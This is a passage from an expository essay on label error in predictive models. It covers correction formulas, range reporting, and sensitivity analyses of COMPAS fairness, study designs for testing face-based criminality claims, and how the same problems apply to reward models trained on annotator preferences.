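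With both rates in hand, a developer can change how the model learns. Let L₁ be the penalty a prediction would incur if the person had the trait, and L₀ the penalty if the person did not. The developer uses these penalties instead:

- for a person with the label, ((1 − f)L₁ − (1 − s)L₀) / (s − f)
- for a person without it, (sL₀ − fL₁) / (s − f)

Averaged over the chance of being labeled, a person with the trait contributes exactly L₁ and a person without it contributes exactly L₀, just as they would if the developer had the true labels.

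Guerdan and colleagues tried this on simulated data with 60,000 cases. The table shows how accurately each model predicted the true outcome:

| False-label rate | Missed cases | No correction for label error | Estimated error rates | True error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 51.4% | 69.1% | 73.7% |
| 10% | 30% | 68.2% | 66.0% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 72.5% |
| 30% | 10% | 67.8% | 68.4% | 74.3% |
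| 40% | 0% | 61.9% | 64.6% | 75.0% |

A model trained on the true outcomes reached about 77%. Correction with the true error rates came close to that in every row. Correction with estimated rates helped a lot in the first row but hurt in the second and third, even though the simulation satisfied the assumptions behind the estimates. In the third row the two kinds of error balance, so a person with a 50% chance of having the trait also has a 50% chance of having the label. An uncorrected model therefore puts its cutoff in the right place, and correcting it only adds noise.

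The assumptions can also fail in real data. Guerdan and colleagues took records from a health-insurance lottery and a job-training trial and added known label errors. Estimates that assumed some people were certain to have the outcome did badly. In the health data, nobody's estimated risk exceeded about 85%. The researchers could discover this only because they had the true outcomes, which a developer who needs the correction would not have.

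Error rates can also change when somebody acts on a prediction. Guerdan and colleagues reexamined medical cost as a label for health need and found a false-positive rate of 37% among all patients but 64% among those enrolled in the extra-care program. The enrolled patients probably cost more because doctors were watching them more closely, so a correction based on one population would be wrong for the other.

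*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) concludes that every such system combines a prediction model, which links the features to the label, with a measurement model, which links the label to the outcome people care about. Developers can learn the prediction model from past data, but they have to assume the measurement model because the data never contain that outcome.

### Reporting a range

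A researcher who can only narrow down the error rates can calculate every answer they allow. Suppose outside evidence gives these ranges for the two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the label | 4.9% | 2.45% |
| Detection rate | 30% to 50% | 15% to 30% |
| False-label rate | 0.5% to 1.5% | 0% to 1% |
| Possible share of offenders | 7.0% to 14.9% | 5.0% to 16.3% |

The lowest share in each range comes from the highest pair of error rates, and the highest share comes from the lowest pair. The ranges overlap so much that either group could have the larger share of offenders, or the shares could be equal. Without any evidence about the error rates, the share of offenders could be anything from 0% to 100%. Ruling out false arrests would raise the minimum for Group A only to 4.9%.

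*Sensitivity analysis* instead takes a conclusion and calculates how much label error would overturn it. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, applied it to the COMPAS risk scores. They considered "hidden recidivists", people who reoffend without being rearrested. To keep the analysis simple, they assumed that the police arrest no innocent people and miss no Black reoffenders, so all the hidden recidivists are white.

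The observed AUC for white defendants was about 0.69. If 5% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12% were, which would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal, it could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. COMPAS could therefore be barely better than chance for white defendants, or much more accurate than the observed AUC suggests. The extremes require all the hidden recidivists to have the lowest or the highest scores among people without a rearrest, which is unlikely but cannot be ruled out from the arrest data.

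When Fogliato and colleagues assumed that people reoffended at equal rates across racial groups, most ways of distributing the hidden recidivists widened the racial gaps in COMPAS's error rates. This result also bears on the argument that those gaps merely reflect different rates of reoffending.

A small number of undetected reoffenders can overturn a claim about calibration. COMPAS passed a test of calibration for Black and white defendants, but it would fail if as few as 20 recidivists, all with a score of 8, had gone undetected. In data from Pennsylvania, a different score seemed to overestimate the risk from white offenders, but that finding could disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped notice. Pennsylvania might therefore adjust the score to correct a bias that exists only in the arrest records.

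Overall accuracy can be more robust to label error. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) flipped positive labels in one racial group of the COMPAS data. Flipping a fifth of them made no real difference to balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. Flipping all of them reduced it from 0.67–0.69 to 0.55–0.57. The amount of label error a researcher can tolerate therefore depends on the claim.

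Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of analysis in *The Fragility of Fairness*. The user draws a causal diagram of the suspected errors and sets limits on their size, and a program finds the range of values that a fairness measure could take. Across standard datasets, realistic errors often made the range too wide to be informative. The most robust measure compared how often a model flags each group, which does not depend on the labels. The least robust measures compared how often the flags are right. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows the same pattern in bail data, where the missing outcomes of detained defendants leave a model's accuracy uncertain but not the rate at which it flags each group.

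A range from 0.51 to 0.84 will frustrate someone who has to make a decision. Assuming smaller errors would narrow it, but each narrower assumption needs its own evidence, because a guess would only hide the uncertainty.

### Collecting different data

New data can answer questions that reanalysis cannot, if the researchers choose data in which the competing explanations predict different results.

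| Design | If the result is positive | If the result is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from one source, all taken before any arrest | Differences between sources do not explain the accuracy, but social class or biased police and courts may | The source probably explained earlier results, although a weak link remains possible |
| Identical twins, only one with a record | Something besides genes affects both the face and the record, or the face affected the label | An inherited link remains possible |
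| People in the same group photograph, some with later records | Camera, lighting and date do not explain the accuracy | Earlier classifiers probably relied on differences between pictures |
| Labels from another institution | The score reflects more than one institution's habits, unless the two share them | The model learned local habits, or the second set of labels is poor |
| Repeated and reworded questions for annotators | Annotators answer steadily, though perhaps under a shared misunderstanding | They lack a firm preference, or the wording or format affects their choice |

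One state's driver's license photographs would suit the first design. Researchers could use pictures taken before any arrest and match people who were later convicted with people who were not, by age, sex, neighborhood and year of the photograph. With 2,000 pictures, a classifier that only guessed would score within about two points of 50%. A result of 50% would therefore be strong evidence against the 90% claims, but it could not exclude a true accuracy of 51%.

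The twin comparison that Bowyer and colleagues suggest would miss any link between an inherited facial feature and a disposition to offend, because both twins would have the feature and a classifier could not use it to tell them apart. Twins are better for testing whether a person's experiences leave a mark on the face. Group photographs of unrelated people, such as school classes, avoid this problem and also match people roughly by age and neighborhood. But people choose their own expressions even in a class picture, and a teenager already in trouble with teachers may not smile.

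*Ground(less) Truth* recommends *outcome cross-validation*, which means training a model on one outcome and testing it on others. The choice of the second outcome matters most. A model trained on arrests in one city may predict arrests in another only because both police forces patrol poor neighborhoods more heavily. Confidential self-reports would be a harder test because their errors have different causes.

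Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some questions in a later session, rewording others, and randomizing the order of the answers to catch annotators who choose carelessly.

Asking annotators the same question twice can supply the error rates for the formula, but only under an assumption about how they make errors. Suppose annotators choose the same answer both times in 82% of cases, and answer A wins 65% of comparisons. If everyone has a settled preference and slips 10% of the time, we would expect 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), and (65 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 69% of annotators prefer A. But we would also expect 82% agreement if 64% of annotators never slipped and the rest chose at random (0.64 + 0.36 / 2 = 0.82). In that case, (65 − 18) / 64 = 73% of those with a preference prefer A.

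### Changing the claim

When label error cannot be corrected and no better data are available, the developer can still claim to predict the label. For example, the developer could claim that a score predicts rearrest within two years in one county under its current policing. Held-out data can test this claim, and the results are modest. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* reports that the best model for rearrest over one to two years is just under 70% accurate.

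*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) tests whether COMPAS predicts rearrest better than it predicts things it should not be measuring. Its AUC was 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. The test recalibrates the score for each outcome and compares the remaining errors. It could not establish that COMPAS predicted rearrest better than it predicted being under 25, and the comparison with race narrowly missed the threshold. Failing the test is inconclusive, and passing it would not show that arrest is a good measure of crime. Still, the score may give a county that buys it little more information than the defendant's age would.

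Renaming the score also doesn't help if a judge still uses it to decide who is dangerous. *Ground(less) Truth* describes the "Oracle Test" of Chouldechova and colleagues, a useful thought experiment in which one imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and considers what concerns remain. If two people behave alike but one is more heavily policed, a perfect predictor of rearrest would still give that person a higher score.

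The equivalent claim for a reward model is that it predicts which answers a particular group of annotators would choose under particular instructions. Developers could test this using Coston's method, by checking whether the scores predict those choices better than they predict which answer is longer. This claim is sufficient for studying the annotators, but too weak to justify training a chatbot, which will produce answers unlike any the annotators compared. A model that predicted the annotators' choices perfectly would also reproduce their factual mistakes.

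When a better label exists, using it is preferable to correcting the original. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* describes arrests for violent crime as more meaningful but less common than arrests in general. The smaller number is often the lesser problem. An estimated rate of 10% has a margin of error of 0.6 points with 10,000 cases and 0.2 points with 100,000, and both are small compared with a bias of several points. Violent-crime arrests need less correction, but still some. Reward modeling has more room to improve its labels, because developers can pay annotators to check facts or run code before choosing a response. For questions of taste, however, there may be no better label than the annotator's choice.

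The remaining option is to stop claiming that the model measures a trait. This is the right choice for face-based criminality models, because there is no known error rate to correct with, no better-labeled set of photographs, and no decent use for a score that merely predicts convictions from someone's looks. An arrest model can still be used to plan jail space without the claim. Developers can also keep using a reward model because the resulting chatbot does well, whether or not the scores measure human preference. They then have to show by some other means that the chatbot does well, and if they ask the same kind of annotators under the same instructions, they will be relying on the original label again.
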